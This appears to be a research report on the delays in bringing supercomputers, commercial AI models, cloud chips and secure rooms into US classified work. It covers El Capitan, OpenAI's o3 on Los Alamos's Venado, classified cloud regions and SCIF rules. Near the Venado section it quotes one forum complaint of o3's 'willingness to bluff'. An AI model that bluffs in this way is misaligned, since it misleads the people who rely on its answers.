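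Regular production was due to begin in September, about six months after the move, but secrecy doesn't explain most of that gap. The manufacturers still had development work to do, and the three laboratories were still adapting and validating their codes, which they would have needed to do on an open machine as well. By August, NNSA was reporting that weapons designers had already used El Capitan for detailed three-dimensional simulations in the annual assessment of the stockpile. The clearest delay caused by classification was the move itself, which took about two weeks plus the time for rechecking and happened only once.

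Livermore's earlier Sequoia supercomputer followed a similar path. IBM delivered it in early 2012, and NNSA announced on April 18, 2013 that the machine had completed its transition to classified work (Johnston, 2013, *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work*). Before the transition, researchers used it for unclassified simulations of lasers, metals and the human heart while they and IBM worked out the bugs. Livermore kept Vulcan, a smaller version with a quarter of Sequoia's speed, for open research. Sequoia and El Capitan, 12 years apart, each took roughly a year to go from first delivery to the classified network.

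A more conventional machine can enter production sooner. Lynx, a cluster of 952 Dell servers with Intel processors, did so in June 2026, less than a year after its announcement in July 2025. It belongs to an NNSA program for commodity systems, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Lawrence Livermore deploys Lynx supercomputer for stockpile stewardship* (2026). Matt Leininger, a supercomputing strategist at Livermore, said in Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* that it would handle some classified workloads. The comparison with El Capitan is loose, because Lynx's time is counted from its announcement rather than its delivery, and neither outlet says when, or whether, it changed networks. Still, it is consistent with the idea that new kinds of hardware add more time to the schedule than secrecy does. El Capitan's users spent years adapting their codes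 to AMD's chips, while Lynx's conventional processors should have required much less adaptation.

### Debugging when the log has to stay

Preparation on the low side helps least when a program fails on the high side. An engineer at a private lab can send the error log to the chip's manufacturer in a minute. A log from a classified run may contain file names, dimensions or intermediate results that reveal something about a weapon, so a derivative classifier has to read it before it can be sent. A memory dump, which records the contents of the program's memory when it crashed, is usually not a text file, so it cannot be moved to the low side by the regular route.

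The manufacturer's engineers often reply with another question. If the review takes half a working day, which is a guess, and the tape transfer takes another hour and a half, three rounds of questions add about two working days. This assumes that every answer from outside comes immediately and goes up over the fast link in 15 minutes. A package mirror doesn't reduce this delay, because the log has to be reviewed and transferred down again in every round.

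Livermore's programmers need this kind of help fairly often. Auten and Epperly quote the head of the compiler team, who says that "large-scale codes often break compilers," and they note that bugs on classified systems need careful handling when hardware vendors are involved. The weapons codes are much larger and older than most code that the vendors' other customers run, and they expose faults that nobody else has reported.

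The usual remedy is to reproduce the fault with harmless input on an unclassified twin, where the vendor can see everything. Livermore and the other two weapons laboratories also hold recurring hackathons on the early machines, where engineers from HPE and AMD work beside the code teams, sometimes for three full days. Livermore has tried to have at least two compilers for each machine, so that a team waiting for a fix to one can switch to the other. This helps less than it used to, because most compilers are now built on the open-source LLVM and may share its bugs.

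Some faults appear only with classified input, or only on more nodes than Tuolumne has. Programmers have to find these faults on El Capitan, with whatever help is available on the classified side.

Livermore's programmers now get some of their help from AI. LLNL gives its staff access to recent commercial language models through a managed service, but forbids them to use it with classified data. For classified work they have LLamaMe, which runs models with downloadable weights on Livermore's own computers. LLamaMe opened in the unclassified zones in September 2024 and was due on the classified side in April 2025, according to LLNL's *LLamaMe LC user meeting* (2025). The classified version has since added Meta's Llama 4 Scout and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, according to LLNL's *Bulletin 598*. A programmer can show either model a classified crash log without waiting for a reviewer, but can't show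 it to the newer commercial models that colleagues use on unclassified systems.

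## A commercial AI model on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer

Los Alamos runs a copy of OpenAI's o3 on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. o3 is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI otherwise offers it only as an online service, whereas Livermore's classified chatbot service runs models whose weights anyone can download. Enough of the deployment's history is public to estimate how long a leading company's model took to get from ordinary customers to weapons scientists.

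### From the ribbon-cutting to classified use

HPE and Nvidia delivered Venado in March 2024, and officials cut the ribbon on April 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024). The machine has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, which combine a conventional processor with a graphics processor, and 920 chips with only conventional processors.

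Like El Capitan, Venado spent roughly its first year on unclassified work. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), one team used it to run tens of thousands of quantum-mechanical calculations a day and took no more than 24 hours to train new models of how atoms interact. Without Venado, the calculations for each model would have taken weeks. This fast AI development produced specialized scientific models, not chatbots, and took place before Venado moved to classified work.

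Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced its agreement with OpenAI on January 30 and said that Venado would move to a classified network, where scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI (2025) promised "o1 or another o-series model" and said that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety.

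In May 2025, OpenAI staff brought o3's weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 Vox article by Joshua Keating, who had visited the laboratory in January. The guards were presumably protecting OpenAI's property rather than government secrets.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
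| March–April 2024 | Venado arrives and opens for unclassified research |
| January 30, 2025 | Los Alamos and OpenAI announce their agreement |
| April 16, 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 to the public |
| May 2025 | OpenAI delivers o3's weights to Los Alamos |
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| August 28, 2025 | Los Alamos announces that o3 is running on Venado, now on a classified network |

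The table omits the date of the network move because the sources disagree about it. On May 1, 2025, the laboratory wrote of Venado's new role "as it moves to a classified network" and quoted Mark Chadwick, an associate director, who said the move "happened quickly" because AI was advancing so fast. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said the machine had moved "earlier this year." NNSA (2025) used the same phrase that day, but its text is nearly identical to the laboratory's, so it adds little independent confirmation. Vox puts the move in August.

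These dates may refer to different stages of the move. Staff have to disconnect the machine, connect it to the new network, check it, get it authorized and let users back in. Los Alamos could have begun in the spring and opened Venado for classified work in August. Vox may also have mistaken the announcement date for the date of the move. The spring seems more likely for the move itself, because "earlier this year" would be an odd way to describe something that happened the same month.

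### The lag behind the public version

The August announcement came 134 days after o3's public release. In that time, OpenAI had released o3-pro, which uses more computing power for each answer, and two gpt-oss models with downloadable weights. GPT-5, o3's successor, came out three weeks before the announcement. The classified users were therefore one generation behind when the laboratory presented their model as OpenAI's latest.

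The lag may have been shorter if scientists began using the model before the announcement. If the network move was already complete when the briefcases arrived in May, some scientists could have used o3 on classified problems within weeks of its public release. The lag was probably closer to the longer figure, though, because the laboratory also had to install and test the model.

Little of this lag came from carrying the weights to Los Alamos. OpenAI delivered them two to six weeks after the public release, and the remaining three to four months came after they had arrived. Nobody has published how much of that time went to security approvals, the network move or ordinary engineering. OpenAI's software normally runs in commercial data centers, so adapting it to an HPE supercomputer would probably have taken some time at an unclassified site too.

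The wait was seven months, counting from the January agreement, but it meant the laboratory got o3 instead of o1, the newest full model in the series when the two sides signed. A customer that waits for its facility to be ready can take the newest model available then, as long as the contract doesn't tie it to an older one.

Much of the 2025 delay looks like a start-up delay, because Venado had to change networks only once and a second model should be able to reuse much of the preparation for the first. The time taken to replace o3 would be a better guide to the recurring delay, but neither Los Alamos nor OpenAI appears to have announced a replacement. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), published that December, said only that the company had put "advanced reasoning models" on Venado. Vox's article four months later mentioned no model newer than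 o3. An upgrade may have happened in secret. If it hasn't, Venado's users in December 2026 are working with a model that the public first got almost 20 months ago.

How often a laboratory replaces its model affects its users as much as the delivery time does. If each model is *a* months old when classified users get it and stays in service for *k* months, its average age during use is *a* + *k*/2. With a lag of 4.5 months and a new model every year, the average age is 10.5 months. Reducing the lag to one month would lower that to 7 months, while replacing the model every three months instead would lower it to 6. The replacement intervals are invented, but they show why one quick delivery doesn't keep a classified laboratory up to date.

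The Energy Department may avoid part of the delivery problem by using models it can adapt itself. Reflection AI, a developer of open models, agreed in May 2026 to supply the department's 17 national laboratories with models they can customize for their own data, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). It is unclear whether any of these models will run on Venado.

### One delivery against constant traffic

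A finished model is easy to bring into a classified facility. OpenAI hasn't published o3's size, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up about a terabyte and fit on a single portable drive. It would also fill Livermore's fast transfer system, so using couriers with briefcases is sensible. Once the model is installed, a scientist can type a classified question and read the answer without moving anything to another network. Each exchange should take about as long as it would outside, if enough chips are free.

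Developing a model requires constant transfers in both directions, like the libraries and error logs at Livermore. Maintaining a finished model requires some too. If o3 gives a bad answer to a question about plutonium, either someone with a clearance has to examine the conversation on the classified side, or a reviewer has to approve its release to OpenAI's engineers. The corrected model then has to be delivered again.

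Los Alamos has some experience of the harder kind of work from building Terrier, a chatbot that finds weapons documents on the laboratory's classified network. Its developers began with a search engine and later used language models to summarize the documents and extract keywords. The chatbot now covers more than two million documents. In *Fetching for knowledge*, Bartman (2026) attributes part of the difficulty of building it to the constraints of the classified network. The team also had to limit each user to documents for which they had the right clearance and a need to know. Bartman gives no figure for the time lost. Terrier's developers were also building an application around language models, which is a much smaller job than training a frontier model.

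It isn't clear whether anyone has trained o3 further on classified data. Vox describes the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests as "training data for artificial intelligence," but doesn't say which models were trained on them. The announcements by OpenAI and the laboratory mention only running the model. Venado would be a poor place to train a rival to o3, since leading companies use tens of thousands of chips to train such models.

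AI agents could bring more of the research cycle inside the classified network. Los Alamos has developed URSA, a system of agents that propose hypotheses, run simulations and use the results to plan the next step. NVIDIA wrote in June 2026 that URSA was running on Venado. If all the tools an agent needs are already on the classified network, it can repeat this cycle many times without waiting for a transfer. It would still have to stop when it needed a missing library or a recent paper, as a person would.

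### Demand and usefulness

Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for the model was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he said. Scientists at all three weapons laboratories access it from their desktop computers and use it much as the public uses ChatGPT.

Users may have to wait when a popular tool runs on a fixed number of chips. Venado also runs simulations, and Los Alamos can't rent extra classified computing from an ordinary commercial cloud when demand is high. Neither Grider nor the laboratory has published waiting times or the number of users, so it is hard to tell whether demand exceeded the machine's capacity or only its managers' expectations.

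There is stronger evidence that the model is in demand than that it is useful. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested to Vox that AI could help design explosives that are less likely to go off by accident, or weapon components that are cheaper and safer to make, but these are hopes rather than results. Officials didn't let Keating put questions to the model, and the work that would best show its value is secret. Most of the public praise comes from people with a stake in the project, and Vox discloses that its parent company has a partnership with OpenAI.

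After van der Weij posted excerpts from the article on the forum LessWrong, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, one commenter complained of o3's "catastrophic willingness to bluff" and hoped that the laboratories used it only for tasks whose results they could verify. A forum comment is slight evidence about how weapons scientists work, but it does illustrate a drawback of replacing models slowly, since classified users have to live with an old model's faults after the public has moved on to a better one.

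The network move more clearly hurt unclassified research. Vox reports that it cut off several research projects that had been using Venado. University researchers had also been among the machine's users. Jason Pruet, then the head of Los Alamos National Laboratory's AI office, said in an interview with the lab that Venado had 2,500 graphics processors, while a typical university might have 50 or 100. Moving such a scarce machine to a classified network can therefore speed up classified research while slowing open research.

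### Mission and Vision

The laboratory is therefore buying two large machines. On October 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced Mission, which will be used only for classified work, and Vision, which will be open to unclassified research. HPE will build both around Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which combines Vera conventional processors with Rubin graphics processors.

| System | Purpose | Planned arrival |
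|---|---|---|
| Mission | Classified weapons simulations and AI, replacing the Crossroads supercomputer | First part in late 2026, full system in 2027–2028 |
| Vision | Unclassified research in materials, energy, medicine and AI | 2027–2028 |

Mission will have three parts, Ranger, Sandstone and Starlight, according to a June 2026 newsletter from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ranger is for the most complex three-dimensional simulations. Starlight will come first, as two racks of Vera Rubin equipment due later in 2026, according to the laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). Nvidia designed each Rubin processor to deliver more than 12 times the AI performance of each Hopper processor in Venado, but the laboratory has not yet confirmed this on the finished machines.

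The dates for Mission and Vision have become less precise. In October 2025 the laboratory expected both systems to be running in 2027, if Congress provided the money. In July 2026 NNSA (2026) said they would be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028. The schedule may have slipped by up to a year, or NNSA may have been referring to when the last parts would be installed rather than when operations would start. Vox had reported that both machines would debut in the summer of 2026, but the laboratory was then expecting only a first Vera server for its test bed. Secrecy is unlikely to explain the schedule, because Vision is unclassified and has the same dates as Mission.

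In January 2026 Nvidia said that its partners would sell Rubin systems from the second half of the year. Starlight could bring the new chips to Los Alamos within months of their first commercial use, and the full systems would follow between a few months and about two and a half years after that first use. Mission may face a further wait before it begins classified work. Venado's chips were also new when they arrived in March 2024, but the machine then spent about a year in unclassified use. By the time of the August 2025 announcement, commercial data centers were installing Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Something similar could happen again, since Nvidia's 2025 roadmap schedules Rubin's successor, Feynman, for 2028.

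## Classified cloud regions

When Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network, several unclassified research projects lost access to it. A government team with the right clearances can avoid this kind of trade-off by renting computers instead of buying them. Amazon and Microsoft both run classified cloud regions, which are disconnected copies of their public clouds for Secret or Top Secret data. (A region is a group of data centers close enough together to share a fast network.) AWS advertises that cloud users can start hundreds of servers in minutes. But customers can use only the chips and software that have reached the region, and some arrive a year or more after their public launch.

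### How a company copies its cloud

Microsoft's classified clouds have data centers and fiber-optic cables separate from those of its commercial cloud, and a staff of US citizens, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021). Customers connect through classified networks or dedicated lines instead of the internet.

The software is harder to copy because it keeps changing. On the public cloud, a company's engineers can release an update over its internal network and watch the results. A classified region has no live link to those systems, so someone has to bring each release across the air gap, and cleared operators have to install it and handle any problems.

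The companies publish little about this work, and Amazon's job advertisements are among the more informative sources. AWS has advertised for engineers to deploy its AI services to air-gapped regions and support customers there. In another advertisement, AWS requires applicants to already hold a Top Secret clearance with SCI access and a polygraph, and to accept further clearance by each agency they work for. According to AWS, operators also take turns on call from secure facilities, so they presumably can't fix a fault from home at night.

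In April 2024 Amazon started a team to standardize routine work in its restricted regions, such as deploying software, maintaining servers and replacing passwords and keys, according to its job advertisement *AWS Dedicated Cloud Engineer, Region Reliability Engineering* (2025). Its oldest classified region had been running for about ten years by then. The operators had evidently worked with inconsistent procedures for a long time, although an advertisement can't show how many hours they lost as a result.

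Google has had a similar problem with an unclassified cloud. S3NS, a partner company, runs a separate copy of Google Cloud in France for customers who want independence from Google. *Sovereignty as an SRE problem* (Beckett, 2026) describes Beckett's work on the copy's reliability, which began in 2023. The copy opened in December 2025. Beckett had to mediate between the Google engineers who understood the systems and the S3NS staff who would run them independently. Even with Google's experience and no secrecy rules, making a copy that another organization could operate took at least two years.

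Customers can do much of their own development on the public cloud, just as Livermore's programmers use unclassified twins. Microsoft calls this "build low and deploy high." It works only if the classified region offers the same services as the public one. If a service is missing, customers have to wait for it or rewrite the programs that depend on it.

### The Amazon and Microsoft regions

In 2013 Amazon won a $600 million CIA contract to provide cloud services to the US intelligence agencies (Washington Technology, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*, 2026). In 2014 it opened its first Top Secret region, which it describes as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. It added a Secret region in November 2017, which was also open to government customers outside the intelligence agencies (AWSInsider, 2017). Amazon announced a second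 Top Secret region in 2021 and opened a second Secret region on October 22, 2025 (AWS, 2025).

Microsoft's classified clouds came later. *Introduction to Microsoft Azure Government Secret* (mark_serafine, 2021), written by a Microsoft employee at the time, still described the Secret cloud as new in January 2021. Microsoft announced its Top Secret cloud in December 2020 and opened it in August 2021 with more than 60 services, when the Secret cloud had 73. According to Neowin, Microsoft's unclassified government cloud already had 137 services with the strictest level of civilian approval in late 2020, so the Top Secret cloud opened with a little under half as many.

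Until recently, defense contractors generally had to build their own computer rooms for classified projects. On June 30, 2026, Amazon announced a version of its Secret cloud for contractors and research institutions. The aircraft maker Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to use it. Dave Levy, who runs Amazon's public sector business, told Washington Technology that it would cut the time to set up a classified environment from months to days. That is the vendor's own claim, and a company still needs cleared staff and facilities before it can become a customer. But renting could replace much of the construction work for a private AI lab that qualified.

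### How late chips and services arrive

Nvidia's H100 is the best case for measuring the lag, because Amazon published both the public launch date and the date it announced the product in its classified cloud. Amazon began renting out H100 machines on July 26, 2023 (AWS, 2023), and announced them in its Secret cloud 386 days later, on August 15, 2024 (AWS, 2024). For most other products, one of the two dates is missing. Where the public launch date is missing, the table below uses the date the product was released or approved in an unclassified government cloud. That date comes after the public launch, so the resulting lags are minimums.

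| Product | Earlier date | Classified availability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips, Amazon | Public launch, July 26, 2023 | Secret, August 15, 2024 | 386 days |
| Nvidia B200 chips, Amazon | Public launch, May 15, 2025 | Date missing | 356 days to the unclassified government cloud |
| Nvidia H200 chips, Microsoft | Date missing | Secret and Top Secret, December 4, 2025 | Unknown |
| SageMaker, Amazon's service for training models | Government cloud, September 27, 2018 | Secret, October 19, 2023 | At least 5 years |
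| Bedrock, Amazon's service for running existing models | Government cloud approval, August 2024 | Top Secret, January 13, 2025; Secret, November 22, 2025 | At least 4 months; at least 14 months |
| Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI models | Government cloud approval, September 2024 | Top Secret, January 16, 2025; Secret, early February 2025 | At least 3 months; at least 4 months |

The B200 row suggests that classification explains only part of the delay for chips. GovCloud, Amazon's region for sensitive but unclassified government work, has no air gap, yet its customers waited almost a year for the B200. *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances powered by NVIDIA B200 GPUs now generally available* (AWS, 2025) announced the public launch, and AWS (2026) published the GovCloud notice on May 6, 2026. The GovCloud wait was only 30 days shorter than the Secret cloud's wait for the H100. The comparison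 is rough because the chips are different and supplies may have been tighter for one than the other.

Amazon can also give government customers early access to new hardware. When the newer B300 reached GovCloud, the notice reposted on daily.dev listed only one other region offering it, in Oregon.

Microsoft's H200 announcement, *Unlocking New Possibilities* (2025), came nearly seven months after Amazon's public customers started using the next-generation B200. Similarly, Amazon's Secret customers received Nvidia's smaller A10G chip in October 2023, ten weeks after the H100 reached the public cloud.

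SageMaker took by far the longest of these services to reach a classified region. It came to GovCloud in September 2018 (AWS, 2018) and to the Secret region five years later (AWS, *Introducing Amazon SageMaker*, 2023). Until then, anyone who wanted to train models in the Secret region had to assemble the tools themselves. Bedrock and Azure OpenAI reached classified regions much sooner after their approval for unclassified government use, probably because government demand for AI had grown so much.

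New services sometimes reach Top Secret clouds before Secret ones. Bedrock reached Amazon's Top Secret cloud in January 2025 (AWS News, *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AWS Top Secret*, 2025), and AWS announced it for the Secret cloud ten months later (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock is now available*, 2025). Azure OpenAI also got its Top Secret approval before its Secret one. Intelligence agencies were Amazon's first classified customers, which may have helped them get new services sooner.

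Announcement dates can exaggerate a lag. The Defense Information Systems Agency approved Azure OpenAI for Secret data in early February 2025, but Microsoft didn't publicize this until April 16, in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025). The table is also biased toward shorter lags, because a product that never reaches a classified region has no lag to measure.

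Adding a new model to a service that is already running takes less time. Microsoft added OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to its Secret and Top Secret clouds on January 15, 2026, on an "accelerated release timeline" (Microsoft, *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability*, 2026). The announcement doesn't give the model's public release date, but it must have been later than August 7, 2025, when GPT-5 came out, so the lag between public release and classified availability was under 162 days and could have been much shorter. Microsoft had already done most of the start-up work, which Los Alamos still had to do when it received o3.

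For a team that trains models, getting chips late is a more lasting problem than getting models late. Amazon publicly launched its H100 and B200 machines 659 days apart. If a classified region always received new chips 386 days late, its users would be a generation behind about 59 percent of the time. Amazon advertises the B200 machines as up to twice as fast as its earlier P5en machines. At twice the speed, a team in the classified region would do about 29 percent less computing on average than a public cloud rival with the same number of chips. The loss would be smaller for work that depends more on people's time than on chips.

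### Where the time goes

Microsoft's first chatbot for spies needed time for both engineering and approval. The company spent 18 months getting a model based on GPT-4 to work on an isolated cloud, and had to overhaul an existing supercomputer in Iowa, according to *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024). William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said the team wasn't sure how to go about it when it started in 2022. The service went live on May 2, 2024, but intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it.

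Azure OpenAI received its Top Secret authorization on January 16, 2025, according to Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025). If this was the same service, which seems likely, accreditation took eight and a half months, or about a third of the total. By then Microsoft was advertising GPT-4o, a newer model. The Top Secret cloud itself had a similar wait. When Microsoft announced it in December 2020, Neowin reported that it was ready and awaiting government accreditation, and it opened eight months later. Some engineering probably continued during both waits.

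Much of the engineering is finding and replacing links to the outside. A program may download a component during installation or send an alert to an outside messaging service, and its developers may have forgotten that it does so. Cloud services also depend on each other. SageMaker reads its training data from Amazon's storage service and writes the finished model back to it, so it can't work in a new region until the storage service does.

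The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends blocking all outgoing traffic from an AI system and seeing what breaks. It reports that most teams find five to fifteen outside connections they didn't know about. The blog gives no data for this figure, which applies to ordinary companies that isolate their own AI systems. A public cloud with hundreds of services presumably has many more.

A one-time search isn't enough, because the next update may introduce another outside connection. The blog recommends an automatic test that rejects any new version with an unapproved connection. Developers can then make a small correction immediately on the public side, instead of discovering the problem inside the classified region. Google has gone further and designed a version of its cloud to run in customers' own buildings without any connection to the main service.

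The small number of customers can also delay this work. Chappell said that about 10,000 people could in theory use Microsoft's isolated model. An executive choosing between a feature for millions of commercial users and one for 10,000 officials will often choose the commercial feature. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded the government AI company Ask Sage, estimated in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) that the market for adapting AI to secret government work is worth about $2 billion. His figure is a guess, and he sold into this market, but it is tiny compared with what cloud companies spend on commercial AI.

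The same is true for the makers of other software. Amazon's marketplace for its Secret region opened with 170 products from 30 vendors, according to AWS. AWS also has a program that helps its partners with security approvals, which it has since extended to both classified clouds. Microsoft attributed GPT-5.2's quick arrival to requests from agencies, so the companies can evidently move faster when an important customer insists. Some of the lag in the table therefore reflects commercial priorities and would shrink if the government paid more or asked more forcefully.

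### A cloud for nuclear weapons data

On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud it had set up with Amazon for data that is both Secret and Restricted Data. It was the first cloud with an enterprise authorization for such data. NNSA doesn't explain the term, but it presumably means that one approval covers the whole agency, so individual laboratories and factories don't need their own.

Amazon had opened its first Secret region more than eight years earlier, but approval for ordinary Secret data doesn't automatically extend to Restricted Data. There is no public record of when NNSA first applied or whether the new environment uses Amazon's existing Secret regions, so the approval may have taken much less than eight years.

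The cloud is meant to connect NNSA's scattered sites and give weapons designers and production plants the same tools. Planned uses include engineering design, simulation and data analysis. The cloud will also host NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a national program for using AI in science, created by presidential order in November 2025.

Shared tools could remove some of the recurring delays at these sites. In 2004, the Pantex plant had to wait for classified disks from Los Alamos. With shared tools, an engineer there with permission could open a file as soon as the designer saved it. NNSA hasn't published measurements of time saved or said how many AI chips the cloud contains. The big weapons simulations will presumably stay on machines like El Capitan.

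### AI computing inside SCIFs

CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to many of the biggest AI labs, wants to enter this market with Leidos, a large defense contractor. On July 30, 2026, the companies announced that they would put CoreWeave's cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centers for intelligence and defense agencies. CoreWeave "plans to offer" training and inference (running finished models).

In its partnership with CoreWeave, Leidos will handle accreditation, cybersecurity, data engineering and delivery to customers. According to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026), CoreWeave has enough chips for this work but is short of clearance. The partnership lets it use Leidos's experience with approvals instead of spending many years acquiring its own, as Amazon and Microsoft did.

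CoreWeave might bring new chips into classified regions sooner than Amazon and Microsoft because it mainly rents out AI chips, while they have to carry a large catalogue of general services into each region. But it would still have to deal with the same hidden dependencies and accreditation, and so far only a plan has been described.

### Classified and commercial capacity

Amazon and Microsoft don't publish how many AI chips their classified regions hold. Microsoft says its H200 machines can work together in groups of up to thousands of chips, and said in December 2025 that it was expanding capacity in both clouds. Amazon's public H100 clusters could hold up to 20,000 chips in July 2023. In the announcement for its Secret cloud a year later, Amazon promised the same network speed between machines but gave no cluster size. A few thousand chips are enough for many small experiments, but not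 for training a leading model from scratch.

Amazon has announced the largest expansion. On November 24, 2025, the company said it would spend up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025). Construction was due to start in 2026. At the end of June 2026, Levy still called the 1.3 gigawatts a "goal," and Amazon doesn't appear to have announced that any of it is operating.

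The largest AI data center in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* estimated the power available to Colossus 2's computers at 946 megawatts. Amazon's whole plan is about 37 percent larger than this one existing commercial site. The real difference would be smaller if Amazon's figure includes power for cooling and other equipment, as it may.

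No single classified project could use all of Amazon's new capacity either. The plan covers the Top Secret, Secret and unclassified government regions, and Amazon hasn't said how it will divide the total. An equal split would give each level about 430 megawatts, less than half as much as Colossus 2 has. A training run couldn't normally combine the Secret and Top Secret shares, because the two networks are separate. Each level also has two regions in different parts of the country, so its share may be split between them.

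Commercial sites will keep growing while Amazon builds. Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that companies build the largest sites in under two years. If the trend continued until September 2028, the largest site would have about 5 gigawatts. If Amazon built as quickly as commercial companies do, it could finish its expansion by then, and all of its new government capacity, classified and unclassified, would equal about a quarter of that site's capacity.

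## Secure rooms and security clearances

A company can now rent chips in a classified cloud, but to use them it still needs an approved room and staff with security clearances, and many firms have neither. On September 3, 2026, the Pentagon launched the Secure Space Network, a plan to build about 50 mobile SCIFs, equip them with computer systems, and place them where companies lack secure space.

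### Fifty mobile rooms

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, intends to put the rooms on military bases and at sites such as APEX Accelerators, which advise small firms on selling to the government. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies* that the Pentagon also wants to be able to produce more units if demand grows. According to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, the Pentagon had not announced a timeline by the following week.

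The announcement doesn't give the size of a unit either. If each one held ten people, which is a guess, the whole network would seat 500, about as many as one fairly large AI lab. The network is meant for small suppliers that need a few desks and a place to talk.

Those suppliers have complained about the shortage for years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* cites a survey of more than 800 companies, published in January 2024, in which 44 percent ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. The survey records what companies find difficult, not how many rooms are missing, and the federation cites it to support its own proposal for shared rooms. But three senior Pentagon officials acknowledged the problem before Congress in March 2024.

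### What makes a room a SCIF

ICD 705 sets the general rules, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) gives the construction details. Much of the standard wall is ordinary office construction. It has three layers of wallboard on closely spaced studs, with sound-absorbing fill between the studs and sealant along the top and bottom. Builders must finish and paint the wall from the true floor to the true ceiling, including the parts that a false ceiling would hide. If staff will leave secret material out overnight and the building has no other layer of protection, such as a fence or a guarded lobby, builders add steel mesh or plywood to slow a burglar.

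A SCIF has one main door, with an approved deadbolt, a combination lock and a device that checks who is entering. Emergency exits have alarms that are always on. Windows must not open, and air ducts above a certain size need steel bars. When an intruder sets off the alarm, guards must arrive within 15 minutes, or within five if material is lying out and the building lacks another layer of protection. If the alarm system breaks, cleared staff normally have to occupy the room around the clock until someone repairs the system.

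The sound standard requires that a person outside the room can't understand loud speech inside. Rooms with loudspeakers or video conferencing have to meet a stricter standard. A specialist in TEMPEST, the field concerned with signals that leak from electronic equipment, reviews the plans and decides whether the room needs radio shielding.

The specifications class smartphones as high-risk devices because they can record and transmit. Officials may approve such devices only for official business, and only if the government or a contractor owns them and the risk has been reduced. Staff may not use any personal device to process SCI, though officials can still admit a personal calculator or, after a review, a medical device. For engineers, the main loss is probably being able to check a message or look something up without leaving the desk.

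An intelligence agency's accrediting official must approve the concept, the security plan for the building work and the final design before construction starts. A company that builds without these approvals may have to open up finished walls. The specifications also warn that mobile and prefabricated rooms advertised as ready for accreditation may not be. The Pentagon can avoid that problem by agreeing on one design with the accrediting officials and building it 50 times, but each unit will still need approval where it is parked.

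Nearly all of this is a start-up delay.

### Time, cost and the missing contract

The government doesn't publish average times or costs for SCIFs, so the usual figures come from companies that sell property, advice or news to contractors.

| Industry estimate | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, construction and accreditation | 12 to 24 months or longer | Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) |
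| Accreditation | 12 to 18 months | Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025) |
| Cost per square foot | $350 to $1,000 | Area Development |
| Cost per square foot on top of normal construction | $50 to $1,000 or more | ClearanceJobs |

The time estimates are hard to reconcile. If accreditation alone took 12 to 18 months, few projects could finish everything in 12. The estimates probably differ in where construction ends and accreditation begins, and 12 to 24 months for the whole project seems the safer range.

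The cost of secure offices is a small problem for a frontier AI lab. Offices for 500 people at 150 square feet each would cover 75,000 square feet and cost between $26 million and $75 million at Area Development's prices. That excludes the data center, which costs far more whether or not it is classified. A start-up with 20 employees would find even a few million dollars hard to justify, because it may never win classified work.

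Agencies want to see a secure room before they award highly classified work, but a small company needs the award to pay for the room. The Secure Space Network is supposed to solve this problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government makes the problem worse by approving commercial facilities for individual customers and contracts. Contracting officers in a hurry then choose firms that already have rooms, which shuts out newcomers.

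A company that builds now also risks having to rebuild. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) told their law firm's clients that a 2025 overhaul of the rules would require radio shielding in walls, ceilings and doors, and that many existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild. Contractors had to draw up compliance plans by the end of that year, but the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew that requirement on May 4, 2026. Cushman & Wakefield, which advises contractors on property, says that version 1.5.1 of the rules, the older one, remains in force, but that a revision is coming and existing rooms will not be exempt. It advises contractors not to wait, advice that deserves some caution because the firm gains when clients build early. A lab that finishes a room in 2027 could lose it to renovation a few years later.

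### Shared rooms and faster company clearances

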